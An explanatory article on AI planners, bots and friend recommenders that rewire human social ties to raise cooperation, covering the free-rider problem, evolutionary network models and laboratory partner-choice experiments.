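# AI systems that rearrange human social ties to increase cooperation

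## Free riding, social ties and the idea of an AI planner

Some AI systems influence which people deal with one another, such as those that suggest friends on social platforms. Researchers have also built programs that advise members of a group to begin or end particular relationships, to get the whole group to cooperate more. These programs cannot order or pay anyone to cooperate, and can only change the pattern of contacts. One such program, described by McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, raised cooperation among paid participants in an online game. It is less clear whether such a program could work outside a game, who would lose by it, and who would have the right to run it.

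### The free rider problem

David Hume described the free-rider problem in 1739–40 with the example of a meadow. Two neighbours who own it in common can agree to drain it, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners cannot, because the plan is hard to organise and each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

*The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes when free riding happens. Each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, anyone who contributes gives up more than they personally get back from it, and one person's decision has little effect on anyone else's. People can then reason that the good will either appear without their help or fail to appear despite it, so contributing is a waste either way. If enough people reason like this, all of them end up worse off than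 if all had contributed. This conflict between individual and shared interests is usually called a social dilemma. Examples include limiting pollution and volunteering to defend a country.

A social dilemma differs from a coordination problem, in which people want the same outcome but miss it for lack of information, as when two friends wait for each other at different churches. Introducing people to each other can solve a coordination problem, but it doesn't by itself solve a social dilemma, because each person may still prefer that the other do the work.

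Thomas Hobbes's remedy for free riding was a sovereign strong enough to punish. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) lists others that researchers have studied since, including reputation, rewards and letting people change partners. AI systems that rearrange contacts build on the last of these.

### The network cooperation game

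Experimenters study this dilemma with a simple game that real people play for real money. Both McKee and colleagues and Shirado and Christakis put sixteen strangers at a time into an online network. A tie is a link between two players, and benefits pass only along ties. A player's neighbours are the players they have ties to, and together they form the player's neighbourhood. A player's degree is the number of ties they have.

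In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. A cooperator pays a cost *c* for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains a benefit *b*. A defector pays and gives nothing, but still receives *b* from each neighbour who cooperates. Both teams set *c* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.10, which in Shirado and Christakis's game meant five and ten US cents. "Cooperator" and "defector" describe what a player did in the last round, so the same person can switch from one to the other during the game.

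A player with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 3 × $0.10 = $0.30. Cooperating costs the player 5 × $0.05 = $0.25, which leaves $0.05. A player who defects keeps the full $0.30. The table shows every case for a player with five neighbours.

| Neighbours who cooperate | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$0.25 | $0.00 |
| 1 | −$0.15 | $0.10 |
| 2 | −$0.05 | $0.20 |
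| 3 | $0.05 | $0.30 |
| 4 | $0.15 | $0.40 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.50 |

A player with *k* neighbours, *m* of whom cooperate, earns *mb* − *kc* by cooperating and *mb* by defecting. Defecting therefore earns *kc* (here $0.25) more in any single round, however many neighbours cooperate. Yet if everyone cooperates and has five ties, each person earns $0.25 per round, whereas if everyone defects, they earn nothing. A lone defector among cooperators earns the most, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns the least. Game theorists call this a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma.

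Under the formula, cooperation also costs more as a player gains ties. With ten neighbours, defecting saves a player $0.50 a round, twice as much as with five. Since *b* is twice *c*, a cooperator comes out ahead only when more than half of the neighbours also cooperate. Shirado and Christakis started each participant with $1.00, so a player who cooperated with five neighbours and got nothing back would have spent it all in four rounds.

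Each player makes one choice per round, and it applies to all neighbours. Players cannot cooperate only with the neighbours who cooperated, so the only way to treat one neighbour differently from another is to cut the tie. The game runs for many rounds, and the experimenters did not tell players how many. If players knew which round was the last, they would have no later rounds to consider, and the reasoning for a single round would apply in full.

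### How a network sorts people

In a static network, ties stay the same for the whole game. In other networks, players can rewire, making or breaking ties on their own initiative or at someone's suggestion. Rewiring can sort people by what they do. In *Mixing patterns in networks*, Newman studies assortative mixing, the general tendency of people to have ties to others who resemble them in language, race, age or even sociability. In the cooperation game, players are compared by their last choice, so a network is assortative when cooperators have more ties to cooperators, and defectors to defectors, than chance would produce.

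Players' earnings depend on who their neighbours are. Suppose half of a group cooperates and everyone has four ties. If the two kinds of player mix evenly, each player has two cooperating neighbours. A cooperator then receives $0.20 a round and pays out $0.20, while a defector receives $0.20 and pays nothing. If cooperators are instead tied only to cooperators, and defectors only to defectors, each cooperator earns a net $0.20 a round and each defector earns nothing.

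The average is ten cents per person in both cases, so sorting has moved money from defectors to cooperators without creating any. A group's total gain in a round is (*b* − *c*) multiplied by the number of ties its cooperators hold, so it grows only if more people cooperate or existing cooperators gain ties. A planner that reshuffles partners without changing anyone's behavior or the number of ties cooperators hold only redistributes money.

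### Why new ties might change what people do

A person with a given set of neighbours has the same incentive to defect whether the network is sorted or mixed. A defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing, but would lose money by being the first to cooperate. Rewiring therefore has to work through more than the current round's payoffs if it is to change people's behaviour as well as their incomes.

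Imitation may be one reason that rearranging social ties changes how much people cooperate. People decide whether to cooperate partly by looking at what those around them do. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) explains why this is sensible when partners stay the same: responding in kind helps a player gain from mutual cooperation and avoid being exploited. In tit-for-tat, the best-known rule of this kind, a player starts by cooperating and then repeats whatever the partner did last. Someone who follows such a rule will behave differently if their new neighbours behave differently from their old ones.

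The other candidate is the future income that defectors can lose. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) describes the incentive that arises once people can drop defectors and seek out cooperators. The player in the earlier example has five neighbours, three of them cooperators. If the player defects and the three cooperators leave before the next round, the player earns $0.30 in the first round and nothing after that. If the player cooperates and cooperators then replace the two defecting neighbours, the player earns $0.05 in the first round and $0.25 in each later round. Both strategies have earned $0.30 after two rounds, and the cooperator is ahead from the third round on. In a static network with the same neighbours behaving the same way, the cooperator would fall a further $0.25 behind every round.

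This example is generous because it assumes everyone reacts at once. Shirado and Christakis opened only 5% of pairs to rewiring in each round, not counting the pairs their bots opened. How fast ties can change may determine whether the threat of losing them deters free riding.

Jordan and colleagues add that when new partners are available, a player has a reason to cooperate even among defectors, which is to attract better partners. The player's choice then depends on the neighbours they hope to gain, whereas under imitation it depends on the neighbours they already have.

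These forces can oppose each other, which causes much of the disagreement about how to design such systems. A defector who gains a cooperating neighbour has one more good example to follow, but also receives ten more cents a round without changing anything, five of which come from the new neighbour. Cutting the defector's ties to cooperators removes the profit from defecting, but it also removes the good examples. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger in real people, because it can't be calculated from the payoffs.

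Outside the laboratory, social ties not only carry payments but also let people monitor one another and pass on gossip, which can be false, as Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) point out in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*. The game leaves most of that out. Players have accurate information about what others did in the last round, but know little else about them.

### A planner, a bot and a recommender

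Three kinds of system can influence who has ties to whom, and they differ in the information they use and in what they can change.

A social planner stands outside the group and can see all of it. McKee and colleagues built one that receives the complete network and every player's latest choice, then recommends that certain pairs make or break a tie. The players can accept or refuse. With enough accepted recommendations, a planner could produce almost any network, including one where a player has no neighbours or one where everyone is tied to everyone else.

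A network-intervention bot is a program that participates as a member of the group. Shirado and Christakis placed bots among their players and gave them only the information available in their own part of the network, a deliberate contrast with a central authority that could observe and change everything. The bot has neighbours, cooperates or defects like anyone else, and offers its neighbours chances to make or break ties with other people. It resembles an acquaintance who introduces friends to one another or privately advises them to avoid someone. Because the bot also plays, its own conduct can affect the others.

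The third kind is already in daily use in people recommenders, the parts of platforms that suggest whom to connect with or follow. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a description last updated in December 2024, Facebook's version first gathers candidates, such as friends of friends and members of the same groups. It then ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each profile, and filters out profiles that may break the platform's rules. The predictions behind the ranking include whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it, but not whether the two will cooperate. The recommender also never suggests that users drop existing friends.

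Facebook has far more data than either of the experimental systems, but it lacks the record of who cooperated that both of them depend on. In the game, a computer records this exactly. Facebook's recommender uses signals such as pending requests, accepted requests, comments and likes, and a person can collect plenty of these without ever making a sacrifice to help anyone. A company that wanted its recommender to promote cooperation would first have to decide what counts as cooperation among its users, and then find a way to measure it.

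### Alignment in three questions

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual description of AI alignment, making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, leaves out whose values count. LaCroix proposes asking instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this. Whether a system that rearranges human ties is aligned depends on what goal it has, whether its methods serve the people affected, and who authorised it.

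The goal matters because "more cooperation" can mean several things, and even in a game this simple, achieving one does not guarantee the others. A planner could aim to increase the share of players who cooperate, increase the group's total earnings, or spread those earnings evenly. Total earnings rise if the planner gives more ties to people who already cooperate, even if nobody becomes more cooperative. LaCroix calls this sort of gap a misalignment of objectives, in which the system optimises a stand-in for what people wanted and the two diverge.

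A system may pursue the right goal in ways that hurt some of the people involved. It might raise the group's average by leaving a few members isolated, or by steering cooperators towards defectors whom they then have to subsidise at five cents a round. LaCroix distinguishes the people a system acts for from the people it affects, and argues that a system can perform almost perfectly for the first group while remaining misaligned for the second. A player advised to drop a neighbour may also be unable to tell whether the advice is good for the player, for the group, or for whoever built the system.

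Even good answers to both questions would not settle who may run such a system. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system has the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what gives someone the right to set and enforce those objectives and whether the people who live under the system accept that right. Abiri's main example is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise but left the public asking why a handful of firms should control who gets seen.

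Participants in the experiments consent to the study and can turn down any suggestion they receive, but each tie also affects a second person. Under Shirado and Christakis's rules, one player of a pair, picked at random, decides alone whether to make or break the tie, so a cooperator can acquire a defecting neighbour, and the cost that comes with one, without having any say. Facebook, by contrast, requires the other person to accept a new tie. McKee and colleagues suggest that future systems might let people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether. This would only partly protect them where one side can break a tie alone, because a person who has opted out can still lose a friend who follows the planner's advice.

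## What mathematical models say about networks and cooperation

Theorists often study the cooperation game with imaginary players who copy successful neighbours instead of reasoning. These players are a crude stand-in for people, but they let theorists calculate whether cooperation tends to spread on a given network, and so compare the networks a planner might aim for.

### Copying a successful neighbour

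In the standard model, every player cooperates or defects with all of their neighbours and collects a payoff. Then a randomly chosen player drops their strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring neighbours who earned more. This repeats until everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Biologists call the process death-birth updating because they picture the chosen player dying and the neighbours competing to fill the empty place with offspring.

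A neighbour's chance of winning the place is proportional to 1 + *w* × payoff, where *w* sets how much payoffs matter. Most of the results below assume weak selection, meaning that *w* is tiny. If *w* is 0.01 and two neighbours compete for the place, one with a payoff of 1 and the other with a payoff of 4, the neighbour with the higher payoff wins only 50.7% of the time.

Suppose one random player cooperates and the other *N* − 1 defect. If payoffs made no difference, the cooperator's strategy would take over the group by chance with probability 1/*N*, which is 6.25% in a group of sixteen. A network "favours" cooperation if payoffs push that probability above 1/*N*. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is the value that *b*/*c* must exceed for this to happen.

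In 2006, Ohtsuki and colleagues studied large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, *k*. They found that selection favours cooperation when *b*/*c* > *k*, where *b* is the benefit a neighbour receives and *c* is what the cooperator gives up to provide it. With five neighbours each, the benefit must be more than five times what the cooperator gives up.

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) explains why cooperation gains ground only if *b* is larger than *kc*. The players who compete for an empty place are all neighbours of the same person, so they are two steps apart. A cooperator can only beat a defector two steps away by having more cooperating neighbours than the defector has. Copying tends to produce this advantage, because a player who copies a neighbouring cooperator becomes a cooperator too. On a large network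 the advantage averages one extra cooperating neighbour, which adds *b* to the cooperator's payoff, while helping its own *k* neighbours subtracts *kc*.

In a small group the condition is stricter, because the players who benefit from a cluster of cooperators often also compete with it. The critical ratio for *N* players with *k* neighbours each is (*N* − 2)/(*N*/*k* − 2). For sixteen people with five ties each, that is 14/(3.2 − 2), or about 11.7, whereas the laboratory games described earlier have a ratio of 2.

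| Ties per player, in a group of 16 | Critical benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 21 |
| 7 | 49 |
| 8 or more | no ratio is high enough |

Even a ring, where everyone has only two neighbours, does not favour cooperation among these sixteen players. A planner could not make the network favour cooperation by reducing everyone's ties equally without splitting the group into disconnected parts.

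The effect is also very small under weak selection. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's weight in the contest by 1%. By Allen and colleagues' formula, a lone cooperator in the five-tie network with a ratio of 2 then has about a 5.9% chance of taking over, compared with 6.25% by luck alone. Raising the ratio to 20 increases the chance to only 6.6%. The critical ratio shows only whether payoffs raise or lower this chance, so cooperators can still nearly always die out in a network that favours cooperation.

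The result also depends on the order of events. In birth-death updating, the model first picks a successful player and then has a random neighbour copy them. Players then in effect compete with their immediate neighbours, who are the same people cooperators help. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, prove that when everyone has the same number of neighbours, this version never favours cooperation, regardless of the benefit or the initial number of cooperators. The outcome therefore depends on whether people look for someone to copy or successful people impose their habits on others, and the mathematics does not show which is more realistic.

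Chen and colleagues also studied where to place cooperators, which is relevant to systems that add cooperative bots to a group. Under death-birth updating, placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio. Scattering cooperators at least three steps apart can raise it, so adding more of them sometimes hinders cooperation. Placement matters most in small groups, because on very large networks the ratio approaches *k* for every starting arrangement.

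### Choosing the network

In real networks, some people have far more ties than others. Allen and colleagues solved the weak-selection problem for any network by tracing strategies backwards. A player copied their strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another neighbour, and so on. Under weak selection, this trail is close to a random walk, a path that moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. If two players' trails meet, both players got their strategy from the same source, so they behave alike. The longer the trails take to meet, the more time the two players spend behaving differently.

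Let *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ be the average meeting times for players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. The critical ratio is then

(*b*/*c*)* = *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁).

*t*₂ measures how long a cooperator bears a cost that a competitor two steps away avoids. The competitor's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator, so *t*₃ − *t*₁ measures how much longer the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than the competitor's do. For sixteen players with five ties each, *t*₁ = 15, *t*₂ = 14 and *t*₃ = 16.2, so *t*₂/(*t*₃ − *t*₁) is again 14/1.2.

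In a star, one hub has ties to many leaves, which have no ties to one another. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a three-step walk ends at the same kind of place as a one-step walk, and *t*₃ equals *t*₁. Cooperators therefore get no advantage from their neighbours, and the star does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

Joining two large stars with a single tie between their hubs lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2. With *m* large stars whose hubs are all tied to one another, the ratio is (3*m* − 1)/(2*m* − 2), which is about 1.8 for four stars and approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows. Allen and colleagues call such changes "graph surgery". In theory, a planner with enough people could get the critical ratio below the ratio of 2 used in the laboratory by grouping them around hubs and connecting the hubs.

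But I would not build that network for the laboratory game, because the calculation uses each player's average payoff per tie, so a hub that cooperates with fifty leaves pays no more than a leaf does. In the laboratory, a cooperator pays for each tie, and the hub would pay $2.50 a round.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised strategy of allocating social goods in structured populations*, add up payoffs in this way and find that well-connected players bear so many costs that they have trouble spreading cooperation. To address this, they let each cooperator help only some neighbours. Helping a single neighbour tended to give the lowest critical ratio, and helping all of them gave the highest. They then used an algorithm to search for the best recipient for each player. In its solutions, players with few ties mostly gave to players with many, and players with many ties mostly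 gave to players with few. The laboratory rules do not allow such selective giving.

Allen and colleagues' other way to lower the critical ratio is to strengthen a few ties. Suppose everyone in a large population has five equal ties, so that the ratio is 5. If one of each person's ties becomes ten times as strong as each of the others, so that the two people interact and copy each other ten times as often, the ratio falls to about 1.9. As the strong tie grows further, the ratio approaches 1, the point at which any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost can spread. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) describes this effect using "effective degree", a count of a person's neighbours that takes the strength of each tie into account. A system that keeps suggesting new acquaintances raises the effective degree, which in this model makes cooperation harder.

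The outcome also depends on how the ties are arranged. Allen and colleagues computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. About 71% could favour cooperation, and the ratio they needed was always higher than the average number of ties. But critical ratios varied widely among networks with the same average. Even among the 112 possible connected networks of six people, some match another network in every player's number of ties but have a different critical ratio. A planner that follows this theory therefore needs to know who is tied to whom across the whole group.

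### Ties that respond to behaviour

The models so far keep the network fixed while strategies spread over it. *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking* (Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) introduces active linking, in which ties form and break at rates that depend on the two players' strategies. These rates determine what fraction of the possible ties between each pair of strategies exists at any moment. If ties change much faster than strategies, the model is equivalent to one in which everyone meets everyone and each payoff is multiplied by the matching fraction.

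In a hypothetical example with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the same ratio as in the laboratory, 90% of pairs of cooperators have a tie at any given time, but only 30% of mixed pairs do.

| Player and partner | Payoff from a tie | Pairs with a tie | Payoff × fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1 | 30% | −0.3 |
| Defector with cooperator | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
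| Defector with defector | 0 | any | 0 |

In a population of cooperators, cooperating now earns 0.9 per potential partner and defecting only 0.6. In a population of defectors, cooperating still loses 0.3 and defecting loses nothing. The social dilemma has become a coordination game, in which the better choice is to do what most others do. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.2*x* − 0.3 and a defector 0.6*x*. These payoffs are equal at *x* = 0.5, so cooperation spreads when more than half of the players cooperate and shrinks when fewer do.

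The tipping point is lower when there are fewer ties between cooperators and defectors. If only 10% of cooperator-defector pairs have a tie, cooperation spreads when at least 12.5% of the group cooperates at the start. If 45% or more of these pairs have a tie, it never spreads. Ties between defectors have no effect, because neither side gains anything from them. In this model, a planner could make cooperation spread by keeping cooperators and defectors apart, without persuading any particular defector to change, but would fail in a group that started below the tipping point.

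In *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, Yoshino and Masuda (2010) simulated 100 players with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 to test how much this depends on the details of the model. Cooperation survived when they averaged payoffs instead of adding them up, when some players attracted far more ties than others, and even when ties between cooperators broke more easily than ties between defectors. Cooperation was hard to achieve under birth-death updating. In the successful cases, it needed fast-changing ties and plenty of cooperators at the start. Shirado and Christakis's game falls far short of the first condition, because players could change their behaviour much faster than their ties.

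*Coevolutionary games* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2009), a review of such models, raises a more basic objection. If the rules steer cooperators towards cooperators and defectors towards defectors, it is no surprise that cooperation does well, because the modeller has built the sorting into the model. I think this is right as an objection to using such a model as an explanation, since it doesn't show where the sorting comes from. The objection matters less for a planner, whose job is to supply the sorting.

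In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts model players who all want cooperators as neighbours. A player with a defecting neighbour tries to replace that tie with a tie to one of the defector's other neighbours. If the two disagree about whether to keep the tie, the one with the higher payoff is more likely to get their way. Only ties between cooperators satisfy both sides, so these last longest, and cooperators end up linked to each other without a rule that sorts them. Above a critical speed of rewiring, cooperators eliminate defectors.

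A later model, *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), lets the speed at which individuals change partners evolve. Defectors come to switch faster than cooperators, because nobody wants to keep them and they must constantly look for new people to exploit. Cooperators settle into long relationships where they face no risk of exploitation. Fast switching keeps defectors from dying out, so making it easier for everyone to find new partners also helps defectors.

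### Switching without looking

Facebook's recommender, as described earlier, has no record of who cooperated. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) bears on whether a system without that information could still help, because it studies networks that change at random times, regardless of what anyone is doing. In its main example, half of the population forms a star and the other half is a dense community where everyone is tied to everyone else. A single tie connects the halves, and from time to time they swap structures.

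With seventeen or more players, neither arrangement favours cooperation at any ratio if it stays fixed. But switching between the two often enough favours cooperation once the ratio exceeds about 7. Cooperators spread quickly in the star and decline more slowly in the dense half. On a fixed network they then stop spreading, because defectors exploit any cooperator at the border of the dense half and eventually spread into the star. A switch before this happens turns the dense half into a star, where the remaining cooperators can spread.

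In a larger example with 1,200 players and several communities, switching between networks cut the critical ratio from about 188 to 3.5. But this benefit depends on the communities changing density at different times. Random switching between networks without communities breaks up clusters of cooperators and makes cooperation harder. A recommender that reshuffles ties without regard to network structure could therefore help or hinder cooperation, depending on the network it starts with.

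### Prosperous networks that collapse

A group's earnings grow with the number of ties its cooperators hold, so a planner trying to make the group richer has a reason to add ties. But adding ties raises *k*, and the rule *b*/*c* > *k* suggests that this can make cooperation harder to sustain. *Prosperity is associated with instability in dynamical networks* (Cavaliere, Sedwards and colleagues, 2011) shows how this can happen over time.

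In one model, a newcomer joins and a random member leaves at each step. The newcomer picks a role model, favouring high earners, and nearly always copies that person's strategy. The newcomer then forms a tie to the role model with probability *p* and to each of the role model's neighbours with probability *q*. Cooperators and defectors join and leave by the same rules, so any difference between their networks comes from what they earn.

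In simulations with 100 players and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, cooperation was stable at *q* = 0.6, but the cooperators formed small, separate clusters and earned little. Raising *q* connected the clusters and made the group richer, but it also gave defectors a dense network to exploit. A defector who arrived among well-connected cooperators earned a lot, newcomers copied it, and defection spread. The network then fragmented, because defectors earned nothing from one another and no longer attracted newcomers to well-connected positions. Later, a few cooperators would connect and rebuild the network. Average prosperity peaked close to the value of *q* at which these swings between cooperation and defection were most frequent, while defectors dominated when *q* was near 1.

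The network broke down only after defectors had taken over, so a planner that monitored the number of ties would notice the problem too late. The planner would have got little warning from the weak-selection formula either. For 100 players and *q* = 0.85, the formula gives a critical ratio of about 1.07. The simulated network still collapsed repeatedly at a ratio of 3, so cooperation can be fragile even when it is favoured on average.

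Facebook's recommender suggests friends of friends, which works somewhat like raising *q*. The comparison is loose, since Facebook users don't replace one another at random or inherit a stranger's habits. Still, it suggests that a system rewarded for the number of new ties could make a cooperative group richer and easier to exploit.

### Bots as neighbours

*On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a fixed network in which bots occupy some positions, chosen at random. The bots follow a rule that never changes, and they don't suggest or cut ties. The other players copy one another by death-birth updating, and in the basic model they don't copy the bots.

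Players neither gain nor lose anything from a neutral bot. The other kind of bot resembles tit-for-tat, so a cooperator earns *b* − *c* from it, as from a fellow cooperator, and a defector earns nothing. If everyone has four neighbours and *b*/*c* is 2, the basic rule *b*/*c* > *k* is not met. Even then, according to Fu and colleagues' formulas, cooperators come to outnumber defectors in the long run if tit-for-tat bots fill more than a third of the places in the network, or neutral bots fill more than two thirds.

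A bot that does nothing can help because it takes up a place in the network, leaving people with fewer ties to one another. Rearranging the formula for neutral bots gives *b*/*c* > *k* − *p*(*k* − 1), where *p* is the share of bots. This is the old rule with a smaller number of neighbours. Leaving the bots' places empty would have a similar effect.

Too many bots reduce cooperation, because they separate cooperators from each other and from defectors who might copy them. As bots fill nearly the whole network, the remaining players have almost nobody to imitate, and cooperation returns to one half. Cooperation is highest at an intermediate share of bots. In simulations with 800 places, four neighbours each and a ratio of 3.5, that share was between 40% and 50%, and somewhat lower for tit-for-tat bots than for neutral ones.

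With that many bots, a person with four neighbours would have about two human ones left. A planner that judged success by the share of people cooperating would count this as an improvement even if people were doing less for one another in total. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations in which large language models controlled the bots, and again found that an intermediate share of bots worked best. The "normal" players in those simulations were still programs that copied their neighbours.

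### Players who cannot look ahead

New ties might change behaviour because people imitate their neighbours or because they cooperate to avoid losing partners, but the models include only imitation. A defector who loses every cooperating neighbour doesn't learn from the loss, and changes only by happening to copy someone else. The ratio of 11.7 for sixteen players therefore doesn't prove that people would fail to cooperate at a ratio of 2. If people respond to the threat of losing ties, they may cooperate where imitators would not, which is one reason to run experiments in which people choose their own partners.

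The laboratory game is also far from weak selection. Allen and colleagues checked their formula in simulations and found it accurate when cooperating reduced a player's reproductive rate by up to 2.5%. In the laboratory game, one round of cooperation with five neighbours uses up a quarter of a participant's starting money. For stronger selection, no efficient method can determine the outcome on every network unless P = NP, an unproved statement that most computer scientists believe to be false.

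The models and the experiments also measure different outcomes. The models give the probability that one strategy takes over, however long that takes, whereas the experiments count how many people cooperate over a limited number of rounds. A network could score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

Fu and colleagues' model assumes that people update their behaviour by imitation, though they acknowledge that people may not do so. None of these models includes people who cooperate among defectors to attract better partners, like the player Jordan and colleagues describe, or people who turn down a planner's suggestion because it looks like a bad deal.

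## Laboratory experiments in which people choose their own partners

Unlike the simulated imitators in the models, people can worry about losing a partner. Since about 2010, experimenters have put thousands of volunteers into small networks, mostly online, to find out how this affects cooperation. No AI advised the players, so the results are the baseline that an AI planner would have to improve on.

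### Networks that cannot change

In a repeated group game without special rules, cooperation usually starts at 50–60% and falls to about 10% in the last few rounds. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) attributes this decline to people who cooperate as long as others do but cut back once they encounter free riders. A fixed network might slow the decline by letting cooperators cluster, as they do in the models.

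In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed games with 400 players in groups of sixteen. Each group played 25 rounds on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so everyone had four neighbours. In fifteen groups the neighbours stayed the same. In the other ten, the computer moved everyone to a random place after each round, which made lasting clusters impossible. Cooperation fell over time in both versions, with no significant difference between them. The median player earned €15.40 in the fixed groups and €15.00 in the reshuffled ones.

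The players didn't behave much like imitators either. About three quarters of their choices matched what their highest-earning neighbour had just done, but the choices matched almost as often when Grujić and colleagues scrambled the neighbourhoods in the data, which ruled out real imitation. The highest-earning neighbour was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason matched that neighbour.

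A pattern called moody conditional cooperation described the players' behaviour better. When many of their neighbours had cooperated, players who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again, but those who had just defected were less likely to switch. Players also often changed their choice when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, and a cooperator who does this breaks up a cluster of cooperators from the inside.

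Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, offered another explanation for why fixed networks had failed to increase cooperation in experiments. In the models, a fixed network helps only if the ratio of benefit to cost (*b*/*c*) is greater than the number of neighbours, and most earlier experiments had not met this condition. In the grid game, each player had four neighbours, but the ratio was 3. Because the group had only sixteen players, the stricter formula requires a ratio of 7.

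To test this, Rand and colleagues arranged players in a ring, with ties to the nearest one, two or three people on each side. First, 109 people at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a ratio of 6. Cooperation held steady when neighbours stayed the same and declined when the computer reshuffled everyone each round. The team then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games in groups of about 24. The games covered every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a ratio of 2, 4 or 6.

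In three of the nine combinations, the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of those games, while in the other six combinations it kept falling. When players were reshuffled, cooperation declined even in those three, so a high ratio was not enough to sustain cooperation unless players kept the same neighbours. The stricter formula gives thresholds of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for a group of 24, and the ratio exceeds them in the same three combinations.

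A formula about imitators predicts this surprisingly well. Rand and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that when *b* is greater than *kc*, a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost of cooperating. People who are willing to cooperate as long as they don't lose money would then produce the same pattern. The players also seem to have recognised a favourable game. Cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time in the favourable combinations, compared with 14.1% in the others.

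Two earlier experiments met the condition without producing stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that one ran each network only once and the other left players to work out the payoffs for themselves. The evidence for the rule is therefore good, but it comes mainly from one team and one shape of network.

### Letting players change partners

Rand and colleagues' 2011 experiment compared four kinds of network, using nearly 800 online players. According to Jordan and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, groups of about twenty began with a fifth of all possible ties in place. A player who cooperated lost 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

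In one version of the experiment, the ties never changed, and in another, the computer reshuffled them at random. In the other two, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done and could make a tie or break the existing one. Cooperation stayed high in the 30% version and declined in the other three.

Players kept or sought ties with cooperators and broke ties with defectors, much as the theory predicts. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first*, defectors were also twice as likely to become cooperative after others shunned them. This suggests that losing ties changes how people behave as well as whom they are connected to. But the experimenters did not randomly assign who was shunned, so the defectors who lost ties may have differed from the rest in other ways.

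The computer chose the pairs in this experiment, and the other person could not refuse a new tie. Wang and colleagues gave their players more control. Groups of 24 played twelve rounds, and players could see what everyone in the group had done in up to five previous rounds. They could propose a tie to anyone, but it formed only if the other person accepted. Either player could end a tie alone. The experimenters varied how often players could make changes (after every round, every third round or every sixth) and how many they could make each time (one, three or five).

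When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game. It collapsed near the end, falling as low as in the fixed networks. By then, a bad reputation could cost players little future income. This fits the idea that they had been cooperating partly to keep good partners. Partner choice may therefore do little for a group whose members know they will soon part.

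The figures from Wang and colleagues' 94 games come from only 108 people, who each played about 21 times on average. The statistical model accounted for experience and individual differences, but regular players may still have learned habits that newcomers would lack.

### When cooperators drop defectors

Only 10% of the changes that players made to their ties in Wang and colleagues' experiment were deletions, so the threat of being dropped may not have kept them in line. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the ties that defectors proposed, and they rarely cut those ties later. When players could make three or five changes per round, nearly everyone had a tie to nearly everyone else by round four. Players could then cut off a defector and give up almost no chance to add someone better. But when a few defectors appeared, cooperators tended to start defecting themselves.

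Wang and colleagues attribute this to the payoffs. A cooperator lost one point from a tie to a defector but gained four from a new tie to another cooperator, so a cooperator with a limited number of changes gained more by adding a cooperator than by dropping a defector. Defectors gained a point even from one another, so they had no reason to cut any tie. The team therefore ran twelve more games with harsher payoffs.

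| Player and partner | Original payoff | Harsher payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator with defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector with cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Defector with defector | 1 | −1 |

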